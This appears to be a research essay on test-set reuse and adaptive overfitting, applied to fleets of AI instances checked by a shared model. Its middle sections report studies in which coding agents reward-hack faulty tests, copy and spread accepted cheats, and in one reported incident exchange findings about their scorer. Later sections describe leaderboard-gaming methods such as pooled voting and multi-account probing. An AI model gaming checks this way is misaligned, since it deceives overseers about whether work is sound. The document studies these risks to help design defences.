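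The proof relies on differential privacy, a way of randomizing answers so that no single item in a data set has much influence on them. An analyst who can learn little about any one item is unlikely to fit a model to the sample's peculiarities. Dwork and colleagues show that the number of queries Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of times the analyst's results fail to hold up on the test set grows no faster than n².

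They also give a simpler argument for yes-or-no answers. If the answers the analyst has received so far fit into k bits, there are at most 2^k possible histories. Suppose that for each fixed history, the analyst's next step would go wrong with probability at most β on a fresh test set. Then it goes wrong on the reused test set with probability at most 2^k × β.

This argument favors checks with predictable answers. A record of 16,000 yes-or-no answers normally takes 16,000 bits. If at most ten of the answers are "no", it's enough to list which ones, and there are so few possible lists that about 118 bits can identify any of them. SparseValidate, a second method from the same paper, uses this idea.

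Hardt and Ullman proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014) that no computationally efficient method for answering adaptive queries can stay accurate on more than about n³ of them in the worst case. The proof makes the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

In the proof, an analyst who knows the population but not the sample uses the answers to roughly n² carefully designed questions to identify one item of the sample. The analyst leaves that item out of later questions and starts again. After about n rounds, the analyst knows nearly the whole sample and can easily construct a question that the method answers wrongly. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, reduced the total to about n²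 questions. That nearly matches the roughly n² adaptive queries that Dwork and colleagues had already shown how to answer efficiently.

For a test set of 4,000 items, n² is 16 million. A thousand instances making 16 queries each per round would reach that number in 1,000 rounds. This is only a rough guide because the theorems ignore constant factors and assume an analyst who is trying to defeat the method. But they do rule out a general way of answering that would make counting queries unnecessary, so somebody has to limit the total if queries keep coming and people combine the answers.

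*The Everlasting Database* (Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to a theory of pooling. It treats any set of people who use one another's answers, and nobody else's, as a single "autonomous user". Under its method, each autonomous user can make a number of adaptive queries that grows roughly as n² before they are likely to use up the data. Two groups that ignore each other each have their own query allowance, but if they start sharing answers, the guarantee covers them only as one group with one allowance.

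The constants in this guarantee are too conservative to use directly. Under Woodworth and colleagues' formula, the allowance reaches one query only when the sample has about 1.4 million items, if answers must be accurate to within 10 percentage points with a 5 percent risk of failure. Counting by group is the more useful idea. Woodworth and colleagues add that information can leak between analysts who never planned to collaborate, for example through published results. Something similar could happen in the water fleet if the operator regularly retrains the planner on schedules that scored well. Each new version would then start from the combined experience of every town, even if the instances never exchanged a message.

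### Which results carry over to a checking model

These theorems concern chance error in a finite sample, which shrinks as the sample grows. A checking model's errors may instead be systematic, like the missing pressure surge, and running more simulations with the same model would not remove them. The checking model may also return only pass or fail.

The boosting attack works even if the checking model's errors are not random, because the randomness comes from the guesses. Feldman and colleagues prove that their version works against any fixed set of labels. Suppose every water schedule includes 4,000 minor settings, each with two positions that are equally common in the base distribution and make no difference to the real network. Small fixed errors lead the checking model to favor one position of each setting, and a schedule gains one point for every 40 settings in the favored position.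 The favored positions then correspond to the hidden labels, and the arithmetic is the same as before.

An average schedule gets 50 points from these settings. An isolated instance that keeps the best of its 16 candidates gets about 51.4, and the best of all 16,000 candidates gets 53.1. If the instances pool one round's scores and vote on each setting, they can build a schedule that gets 94, even though each instance drew only 16 candidates, all from the base distribution. Sampling alone would almost certainly not find this schedule, because a random draw would match that many favored positions less than once in 10^800 attempts.

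The extra points from pooling can let a bad schedule pass the check. Suppose the model deducts 10 points for a dangerous defect and passes any schedule that scores at least 50. Without pooling, a defective schedule would fail even with the best minor settings that any instance had drawn. With the pooled settings, it scores 84 and passes. An instance would still prefer a sound schedule with the same settings, which would score 94, so the danger is greatest in towns where sound schedules are rare.

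Inference works here because the errors are spread over many small parts of the plan. The valve flaw, by contrast, is concentrated in a few schedules. Until an instance draws one of them, combining the other scores can't reveal the flaw. Copying is then the only danger from pooling. Real models may fall between these two cases. If moderately fast valves earned slightly inflated scores, the trend across many towns could lead the fleet to the worst schedules before any instance had drawn one.

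Instances can also draw inferences from pass-or-fail answers. The 60 percent vote used only whether each guess scored above or below half. But the less information the checking model returns, the less the instances can gain by pooling. In the example with 4,000 settings, a weighted vote using all 16,000 scores would reach 98 points. If the instances learned only whether each schedule scored above average, they would reach 94. If the checking model returned only the best of each instance's 16 candidates, a vote among the 1,000 winners would reach 81. If it returned only pass or fail, and one schedule in a hundred passed, a vote among the 160 that passed would reach 70.

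These reductions shrink as answers accumulate. After ten rounds under the strictest of these rules, there would be 1,600 passing schedules, and a vote among them would reach 95 points. Random noise also only delays the problem. Noise with ten times the spread of the scores would cut the 98 points to 58, but a hundred times as many answers would bring the result back to 98. Noise that strong would also hide real differences between good and bad schedules. Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report a new score only when it clearly beats the participant's previous best. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improves this remedy's guarantee by adding noise.

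The exact rates do not carry over. In the formulas, n is the number of items in the test set, but in the water example it was the number of minor settings, and another checking model might have nothing that corresponds to n. Even among test sets, the damage depends on the type of problem. Feldman and colleagues attacked ImageNet, which has 50,000 test images in 1,000 categories. Their best attack used 5,000 queries and raised the score by about 3 points, compared with 10 points or more in the coin-tossing example at the same ratio of queries to items. When there are many possible labels, each score gives less information about which one is right. The attack worked best when it used an existing model to narrow each image down to its two most likely labels, so instances that already know something about a checking model's weaknesses may need fewer answers from it.

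The rate for queries fixed in advance also fails here. It depends on chance errors being small in a large sample, but a model with a systematic flaw can be badly wrong about the first plan it checks. Dwork and colleagues' counting argument still holds if β is the probability, given what the instances know beforehand, that a plan is a faulty pass. But the bound doubles with every yes-or-no answer. If it starts at 1 in 100,000, it exceeds 100 percent after 17 unpredictable answers and no longer guarantees anything.

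*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and reports little evidence of substantial overfitting from repeated use of the public test sets. Those competitors were mostly trying to solve the problem rather than deliberately attack the test, and they had reasons to keep their methods from rivals. Instances that serve one operator may share everything by default, and experiments on AI agents are needed to test whether they then exploit a checker more than isolated instances do.

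Limiting feedback also does little to prevent copying. An instance can share a schedule that passed the check even if it doesn't know the score, and the others can use it without further answers from the checking model. An operator who withholds scores to prevent inference would still have to control which plans the instances share, or measure the instances' choices against the original base distribution.

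## Do AI agents that share information exploit a checker more than agents kept apart?

Two studies from late 2026 tested this on AI agents that write computer programs. In both, many agents cheated far more often after seeing another agent's cheat. This is strong evidence that agents copy cheats, and there is some evidence that sharing also makes them more willing to cheat. Neither study shows that agents that share information find more errors in a checker than the same agents kept apart, because neither compared the two at equal total effort. A global budget caps total effort, so only that comparison would show whether sharing makes each unit of effort more dangerous.

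The checkers in these studies were automatic tests, which are much simpler than a model of the physical world. The closest equivalent of a faulty pass is a cheat, a program that passes because of a flaw in the tests without solving the problem.

### What an accepted cheat does to a team

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on six commercial models. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round, and about four-fifths ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

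Every problem came with a visible test file containing one wrong expected answer, so a correct program always failed one test. Agents were told not to get around the tests. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed, stop and report the fault, or cheat by tailoring its code to the wrong answer. Each agent could use its tools up to 20 times.

Luna agents working alone cheated in 7 percent of cases. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. Each team shared a record of the code its members had submitted in the previous round, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if not. In the first round, when the record was empty, 133 of 408 agents (33 percent) cheated. In later rounds, 94 percent of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

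The rise from 7 to 33 percent came from a sentence in the team instructions, not from teamwork. The sentence said that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave it to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. The single agents had not seen a cheat, so the sentence had made them more willing to cheat without teaching them how. Team size by itself made no clear difference. With an empty record, none of 155 agents cheated in teams of 7, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256.

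The gap between 94 and 4 percent may also exaggerate the effect of sharing. Some problems are probably easier to cheat on, which would make both the first cheat and later ones more likely on those problems. Vaid controlled for this by planting a record and varying only what it contained. One accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 44 to 96 percent for Luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Three accepted cheats raised it to 100, 94 and 68 percent.

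Pooling ten comparisons with 1,779 agents, Vaid estimates that seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119 (95 percent confidence interval 72 to 197). A second way of combining the experiments gives 63, about the same change in odds as a rise from 9 to 86 percent. Seeing an accepted cheat had no effect on one model, Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

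None of these comparisons holds total effort equal. Each agent had the same cap, but a team of 16 working for three rounds could use its tools 960 times, compared with 20 for a lone agent. In the experiments with a planted record, finding the first cheat didn't count against any agent's cap. Luna's rate still more than doubled under the same cap, which shows that limiting each agent doesn't protect against copying.

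### A method or a permission?

An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns both how to cheat and that the cheat was accepted. Vaid tried to separate these two effects by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. The odds of copying were 22 times as high when the cheat was labeled accepted as when it was labeled rejected, labeled as accepted but later reversed by an audit, or left unlabeled. This suggests that knowing the cheat was accepted encouraged agents to copy it. But most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled rejected, so seeing the method mattered too.

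In one experiment, Vaid gave single agents a working cheat as an anonymous piece of code, and the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. Attributing the code to an accepted teammate made no further difference. All the agents that cheated wrote their own code, which means they copied the idea rather than the text, and an operator who searched for duplicate submissions would have missed them.

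Honest work can also point other agents to a flaw. When agents saw that six teammates' honest code had failed the faulty test, 14 percent cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. They weren't copying a cheat, because the record showed none. The six failures may have helped them infer that the test was wrong, or may just have made cheating look like the only way to pass. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and any agent could have discovered the fault by running the tests itself.

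If sharing makes agents more willing to cheat in general, they should also cheat more on new problems. The evidence on this is mixed. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on a first problem, 70 percent cheated on a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent respectively. In a larger experiment with networks of agents, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Written notes therefore passed on little of the willingness to cheat, although shared code did pass on the cheat itself.

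### Passing a learned cheat to other models

Vaid's agents could all see the faulty test for themselves, whereas Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied cheats that one agent had learned in training and others had not. They trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on synthetic documents that described ways to cheat the testing program and called these cheats misaligned. They then trained the models by trial and error on 1,461 hard programming problems, rewarding programs that passed. Both models learned to cheat, Qwen mostly by interfering with how test results were reported and Gemma mostly by stopping the tests early.

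These two models were the sources, and the targets were fourteen models without this training, including several much stronger ones. Each target read 3, 5 or 10 programs that a source agent had written for other problems and that had passed the tests, then wrote its own program for a new problem. The researchers used 163 problems that the sources had not trained on and repeated each condition three times. They counted a program as a cheat only if it contained a known cheating device, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter check that blocked such devices. They inspected 400 of these programs, and all were cheats.

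The table shows results for seven of the targets with Qwen as the source. The first three columns of figures give the share of the target's programs that were cheats. For the last column, the source wrote plans in plain language and the target turned them into code. That column counts problems on which at least one of up to 16 attempts was a cheat, so its figures can't be compared with the others.

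| Target model | After reading 3 programs | After reading 10 programs | Through a shared memory | Through plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 16.0% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 11.1% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | not tested |
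| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.9% |

Half of the fourteen targets cheated in fewer than 1 percent of cases after reading ten programs. The Gemma source had less influence, and no target cheated in more than 20 percent of cases after reading ten of its programs. Hu and colleagues suggest this may be because its cheat looked out of place, while the Qwen source's cheat resembled ordinary testing code that a programmer might reuse.

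Controls support the claim that the sources passed on the cheating. When the sources had gone through only one of the two training steps, the highest cheating rate among targets was 2.1 percent. When an untrained Qwen model wrote the plans, no target cheated on more than 1 percent of problems.

The shared-memory test is the arrangement closest to instances with a common memory. In each of 12 rounds, the source and target worked on the same new problem, and the target could consult all their earlier programs and test results. The target's own programs were mostly honest. With the Qwen source, every Claude and Gemini model cheated less often than after direct reading, but Qwen3-235B cheated more often than it had after reading three programs.

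A model that rarely cheats on its first attempt may still cheat on later ones. Hu and colleagues also let targets see the test results and revise their code for up to eight rounds. GPT-5.5, which had read ten of the Qwen source's programs, then cheated on 25 percent of the problems where its first attempt had failed. That rate varied by about 10 percentage points between runs.

All of this is copying, since the targets used errors that the sources had already learned to exploit. It is also a poor guide to what happens when agents spend equal effort, because the sources learned their cheats over 500 training steps, sampling 32 attempts per problem, while a target only had to read a few programs. If each instance had its own budget, the search would count against the budget of the instance that found the error, and the others would get the result using almost none of their own.

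The two studies also differ on which models are vulnerable. The OpenAI models in Vaid's main comparison all copied accepted cheats and the one Claude model never did, while Hu and colleagues found high cheating rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and almost no cheating by GPT-5.5 on its first attempt. The studies tested different model versions and different kinds of cheat. An operator therefore could not safely use a copying rate measured for one model and one flaw to set a budget for another.

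### When a copied cheat spreads and when it dies out

Hu and colleagues next removed the source and let the targets learn from one another in chains of six successive agents running on the same model. Each agent read passing programs by the agent before it. On the full set of problems, honest programs generally diluted the cheats. But on problems that a model solved no more than half the time, several chains kept cheating, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more as its chain went on.

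A short calculation explains the difference. Let x be the share of cheats among the passing programs of one agent, and suppose the next agent reads k of those programs, chosen at random. When x is small, the chance that one of the k is a cheat is about kx. Let θ₁ be the probability that the reader then cheats too, and u₀ the probability that it passes when it has seen no cheats. Cheats make up about kθ₁x of its attempts and honest passes about u₀, which makes the new share of cheats among its passing programs roughly x multiplied by

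R = kθ₁/u₀.

If R is above 1, a rare cheat becomes more common with each step, and if it is below 1, the cheat dies out. Take an agent that reads five programs and copies a lone cheat one time in ten. If 80 percent of its ordinary attempts pass, R is about 0.6. On harder problems, where only 20 percent pass, R is 2.5. (The formula assumes that agents never cheat unless they have seen a cheat. Even with R below 1, a cheat can still spread if it is already common.)

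The measurements fit the theory fairly well. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, when the cheats came with comments justifying them, the estimate of R was 3.4, with a wide 95 percent interval from 1.4 to 6.3. Without such comments, the estimate was below 1. The researchers then mixed extra correct programs into the pool and calculated that the cheats should stop spreading once the extra programs made up about 53 percent of the candidates. In the experiment, the cheats spread with no extra programs, persisted at 36 percent and declined at 53 percent. At 69 percent, all three chains had stopped passing on cheats by the third agent.

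The total number of attempts does not appear in R, so a budget on search would not change whether a cheat tends to spread, but it could change whether the cheat survives its early stages. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of producing a cheat, an agent that makes ten attempts has a 90 percent chance of producing none, and then it has nothing to pass on. With 200 attempts, that chance falls to 13 percent. When a fleet shares one memory, the attempts of all its instances count together. A thousand instances with ten attempts each would almost certainly keep the cheat from dying out, which is a theoretical reason to limit the fleet's total attempts rather than the attempts per instance.

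The calculation assumes that agents pick shared work at random from everything that passed. If the water planners used a shared memory sorted by score, a faulty schedule would be at the top, and the instances would read it far more often than if they picked at random.

Cheats also changed as they moved along the chains. Later Gemini agents wrapped the cheat in otherwise normal code and added more persuasive comments to justify it. Qwen3-235B cheated 87 percent of the time when given ten programs from the sixth agent in such a chain, compared with 16 percent when given ten from the original Gemma source. This is the closest either study comes to a joint discovery, because the chain produced a version of the cheat that the source had not written. However, the agents only improved how the cheat was presented and did not find another flaw in the testing.

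Vaid measured how cheating spread in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted correct code. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Cheating spread slightly further when the links were random (34 percent) than when neighbors were also linked to one another (26 percent), but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

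The copying in these networks occurred under harsh conditions, because honest code could never pass the faulty test. If a checker approved most sound plans, honest successes would be common, which would slow the spread according to Hu and colleagues' formula. Tasks where sound plans rarely pass would be more worrying.

### Choosing the best of several candidates

A cheat can also reach the final result through selection. Hu and colleagues had one source agent and three honest agents each write a program for the same problem. Another agent, the aggregator, read all four programs without their authors' names, saw which had passed, and wrote the final version. It could pick one, combine several or start afresh.

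Every model tried as aggregator delivered a cheat as the final version less than 1 percent of the time when an honest agent's program had also passed. When only the source's program had passed, the rate varied by model. Several models never delivered a cheat, but with the Qwen source, Gemini 3.1 Pro delivered one in 35 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 23 percent. With the Gemma source, Claude Opus 4.7 delivered one in 43 percent.

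This experiment tests whether an existing cheat survives, not whether a team finds new ones. Every aggregator had the same four candidates, but no single agent made four attempts for comparison. The aggregators also had an advantage over best-of-n because they could read the code. A rule that kept any passing candidate would have had to take the source's program whenever it was the only one to pass. A cheat here could score no higher than an honest program that passed, whereas the faulty schedules in the water example outscore every sound one.

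When an agent had to assign each task to one of four coders, several models picked the cheating coder more often than an honest version of the same model, apparently because the cheating coder had a better record of passes. In a fleet, this preference would send more work to the instance that exploits the checker, even if no other instance copied the exploit or discovered one.

### What warnings and reviews achieved

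Warnings worked best before anyone had accepted the cheat. In one of Vaid's experiments, a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and repeated the rule cut the number of agents that copied an unlabeled cheat from 54 to 18 out of 84. In another, 61 of 80 agents copied a single cheater when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after a second. After a warning, 82 percent of agents still cheated if the cheat was already labeled as accepted in the record, compared with 20 percent if it had no label.

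In the networks of 256 agents, cheating reached 12 percent after three rounds when honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30 percent without warnings. The placement of the warning also mattered. Adding a note above an honest agent's code in the record that the agent had given up because of the fault made almost no difference: 78 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the note. Announcing that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

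Vaid also tried an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, 59 went on to cheat, although it was marked as rejected in the record in nearly every case. A checker can therefore catch an exploit and still help spread it if other agents can still read the rejected plan.

Hu and colleagues had agents review their own code before submitting it. This reduced cheating for every model, but most models still cheated sometimes. Separate reviewing agents blocked most cheats, although most of these reviewers became easier to fool when told that a program had passed the tests. With every reviewer, sending rejections back to the planner and coder for another try reduced the number of cheats delivered, in several cases to almost none. Reviewers that let through few or no cheats also rejected some genuine solutions.

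In their theory, a reviewer that controls what agents can share multiplies R by the ratio of its acceptance rate for cheats to its acceptance rate for other passing programs. At R = 3.4, it would have to accept cheats less than 29 percent as often as other passing programs to stop a rare cheat from spreading. Vaid's reviewer was strict enough on cheats to suggest that this is achievable, but the cheats it rejected stayed in the record. Neither study tested whether removing them would help.

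### What an equal-effort comparison would look like

A single agent can cheat more when it searches longer. *SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking by coding agents at each step of a long search. Extra steps did not reliably remove the hacking, and in several settings the worst cases became more severe. A team that searches 16 times as much as one agent might therefore cheat more simply because it searches more.

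*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for honest tasks that could be adapted. It counts the tokens (pieces of text) that a group produces and calculates how many independent agents could run on the same number. It then compares the group with one agent, with a majority vote of the independent agents, and with the chance that at least one of them is right. That chance is the upper limit for any rule that only selects among the independent answers.

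A study of exploitation would replace "right" with "found an error in the checker". Copying alone could not help a team beat the last standard, because agents can copy only what one of them has already found. The team's members would have to find errors jointly or make each other more willing to cheat. With Vaid's figures, 16 isolated agents would each cheat with probability 7 percent. The chance that at least one cheats is then at most 1 − 0.93^16, or 69 percent, and it is lower if a few problems account for most of the cheating. On average, about one agent would cheat. In a team where nearly everyone copied the first cheat, about 15 might cheat, yet the chance that anyone found a cheat to copy could be exactly the same.

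On tasks that don't involve exploiting a checker, teams have often failed to beat isolated agents given the same amount of computing. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared tuned teams with a tuned single agent on 134 simulated household tasks, allowing both the same number of calls to the model. The teams' success rate was 1.5 percentage points higher, a difference well within what chance could produce. In a second comparison, the team had two to three times as much computing as the single agent and still only tied with it.

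He et al. likewise found that when every agent had the same information, existing ways of organizing a group did not beat a majority vote that used the same amount of compute. But when each agent held facts that the others lacked, agents that forwarded those facts did about a third better than the chance that any one independent agent would be right, at least with a 27-billion-parameter model.

Instances that test different plans against the same checking model learn different things about it, because each knows only its own scores. They could therefore plausibly discover its errors together, and combining many weak answers worked against shared test sets under the same condition. The clearest sign of joint discovery outside an experiment comes from the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk,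 Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated exchanged findings about how their scorer worked. They made progress that the investigators thought single agents probably could not have made. To measure how much sharing adds, researchers would have to run equally large groups with and without communication, give both the same total effort, and count the distinct errors each group finds and how often it uses them.

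## What has happened where many people used one test under per-user limits?

Machine-learning competitions have a much longer record than the experiments on AI agents. Many competitors submit work to the same fixed test, usually with a limit on how often each can submit. Some competitors have got around the limits, and one leaderboard let companies publish only their best result, but the best-studied test sets have lost reliability through reuse far more slowly than worst-case theory allows.

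### Thirty accounts at ImageNet

The ImageNet photographs were the basis of a regular image-recognition contest. Its organizers kept the test labels on a server and let each participant submit predictions twice a week. In June, ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015, including more than 40 within five days in March.

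A single account could have made about 48 submissions in that time. The team made about four times as many, an average of about seven from each of its 30 accounts. Even during the burst in March, each account could have kept to two a week. A team can therefore exceed the limit meant for one user while each of its accounts stays within it.

The team had claimed a record-low error rate of 4.58 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for Google and 4.94 percent for Microsoft, according to The Register (2015). ImageNet's organizers explained that extra submissions let a team pick the best of many nearly identical systems and use the test data to decide which methods to develop further.

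The first advantage was probably small. Suppose the test set has 100,000 images and every version of a system has a true error rate of 4.58 percent. Chance would move each score by about 0.07 percentage points. If 200 versions had independent chance errors, the best would look about 0.18 points better than it really was, which is close to Baidu's lead over Google. But the best of the 48 submissions the rules allowed would already look 0.15 points better. Versions of one system also tend to fail on the same images. If any two versions got different results on only 1 percent of the images, the gain from 200 submissions would shrink to about 0.06 points. The second advantage could have been larger, because each new version can build on what the earlier scores revealed.

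The organizers noticed the irregularities more than five months after they began. They declared the results not directly comparable with other teams' and asked the team not to submit anything for 12 months. Deleting the scores would not have removed what the team had learned from them. The request also covered the contest's other tasks, because the tasks shared some data and new work might build on the same results.

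The team apologized for what it called a mistake. Stephen Chen of the South China Morning Post reported that Baidu's own inquiry found a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit. Baidu dismissed the scientist Ren Wu, who told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and a statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies tested many variants privately and published a score only for the one they released.

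*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Meta tested its 27 in one month, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for vision. No academic laboratory tested any private variants between January and March. The paper's conference abstract adds that one provider tested 27 variants and then released a model that ranked second.

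The two sides disagree about how much such testing raises a score. The paper's own figures conflict. Its main text gives a simulated gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, but a summary box gives about 100 points from 10. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the Arena showed one of those models less often than its rivals.

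The Arena's operators put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they add that any provider may test variants, that they published this policy in March 2024, and that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary choice of spread. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, says a variant might rank first because voters prefer it, in which case the leaderboard is working as intended, or because it had lucky votes, in which case its advantage fades as new votes arrive.

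The 17-point gap between the two identical copies is evidence only about luck. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so a gap of that size is unremarkable. With that much uncertainty, the luckiest of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high. LMArena's figure implies an error of about 10 points for the same number of variants, each with more votes. Either error could move a model past a few close rivals.

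Fresh votes correct for luck but not for a consistent bias among voters. If voters regularly prefer something other than quality, a company that keeps their favorite variant is selecting for that bias, and further votes will confirm the choice. To test whether a model can learn such preferences, Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70 percent. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test that resembles the Arena, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that the result is weak evidence about human votes because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items judged by a language model.

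Private tests also provide more of this data. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. They recommend publishing every score and capping how many variants a provider can test at once, perhaps at three. The operators first replied that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. The blogger Simon Willison found this reply disappointing because it left companies with an incentive to test dozens of models and publish the best.

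Arena's policy, updated in April 2026, still allows multiple private variants and states no maximum. Arena marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It therefore relies on new votes instead of a cap on the variants a developer can choose from. This approach would not work for a checking model with a systematic flaw.

### Why the best-known test sets lasted

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image-recognition systems on the same test images for almost a decade. To test whether the scores were still meaningful, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of smaller images, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. If the scores had come from fitting the old images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy on the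 new ones, because the most tuning had gone into them.

Every model in the study was less accurate on the new test than on the old one, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models' ranking hardly changed, and the better models tended to lose less. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, so improvements on the old test carried over to the new one.

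Recht and colleagues think their new images were slightly harder. Paid workers had judged which images fitted each ImageNet category. When the researchers built another test set from the images workers chose most often, average accuracy went from 12 points below the original to 2 points above it. A small change in how they picked the images was enough to cause a 12-point drop. They could not rule out that reuse of the original test set had contributed about equally to every model's drop, which would leave the ranking unchanged.

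Kaggle's competitions allow a cleaner comparison, because the organizer splits one test set in two. Competitors see their scores on the public part, and the other part determines the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the two rankings and found little sign of substantial overfitting. In one competition that Blum and Hardt examined, 200 teams made about 1,800 submissions, and the public part had 3,600 items. The leading submissions did slightly better on the final part than on the public one. If the teams had instead submitted random yes-or-no labels and pooled their scores, a majority vote based on those scores would have been about 71 percent accurate on the public part, with a true accuracy of 50 percent.

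One reason for the difference is that competitors' models resemble one another. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the images, compared with the 62 percent expected if their mistakes were independent. If a new model makes nearly the same mistakes as an old one, chance affects their scores in nearly the same way, so testing the new one adds little risk of a misleading score.

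Mania and colleagues calculated how many models could be tested on the same 50,000 images with 95 percent confidence that every score is accurate to within one percentage point. The standard calculation gives about 257,000 models, and accounting for similarity between the models gives about four times as many. Both figures assume that people choose models without looking at earlier scores. When people do look at earlier scores, Mania and colleagues prove an improvement only if all the models that people might go on to submit are similar enough.

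The way people use scores may also help. Blum and Hardt suggest that an analyst who looks only at whether a new model clearly beats the previous best learns little about the hidden labels. Recht and colleagues add that standard training methods produce only a limited range of models, so few of the models that could exploit the test are submitted to it. The data from Recht and colleagues did not favor either explanation. Feldman and colleagues found that ImageNet's many categories also make each score less useful to an attacker.

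### How the Ladder limits what each participant learns

Blum and Hardt turned the habit of looking only for clear improvements into a rule called the Ladder. The organizer keeps each participant's best score so far. If a new submission beats it by a set margin, the participant sees the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise the participant sees the old best score again.

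With a margin of one percentage point, a participant can see only about 100 improvements, however many submissions they make. Everything they learn from 10,000 submissions would fit into about 1,400 bits, while 10,000 ordinary scores on a test of 4,000 labels would take about 120,000 bits. Having less information gives the participant less opportunity to fit the test by trial and error. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the displayed best score is at most roughly proportional to the cube root of (log k)/n, for k submissions and n test items.

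The rule works well against one person who submits random guesses and combines the good ones. Of 400 such guesses, only about seven would set a new personal best, even if any improvement counted. The person would learn nothing useful about the other 393, and combining seven guesses by vote achieves little.

The protection fails when 400 participants submit one guess each and pool the results. A first submission has no earlier score to beat, so the Ladder reports all 400 scores. If it reports them precisely, the combined vote scores 60 percent again. Rounding to whole points would hide small differences, but about half the guesses would still show as above or below 50 percent. One person with 400 accounts could do the same.

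Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, extends the Ladder's error bound to a participant with M accounts. The bound becomes the cube root of (M log k)/n, up to a constant, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. The number of submissions still has little effect, but a thousand accounts raise the bound tenfold, and the organizer would need a thousand times as many test items to offset that. If the participant opens a new account for every submission, the Ladder is no better than an ordinary leaderboard. Zheng did not find an attack that causes as much error as the bound allows, so the Ladder may perform better in practice.

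Two accounts can be enough to learn all the right answers to a test if the leaderboard shows exact ranks, even when it hides every score. In Zheng's example, a participant submits a random guess from one account, then changes one label and submits the result from the other. The ranks show which version is better. The participant then changes another label in the better version, submits it from the account that is behind, and sees whether that account moves ahead. The participant repeats this until each label has been tested once.

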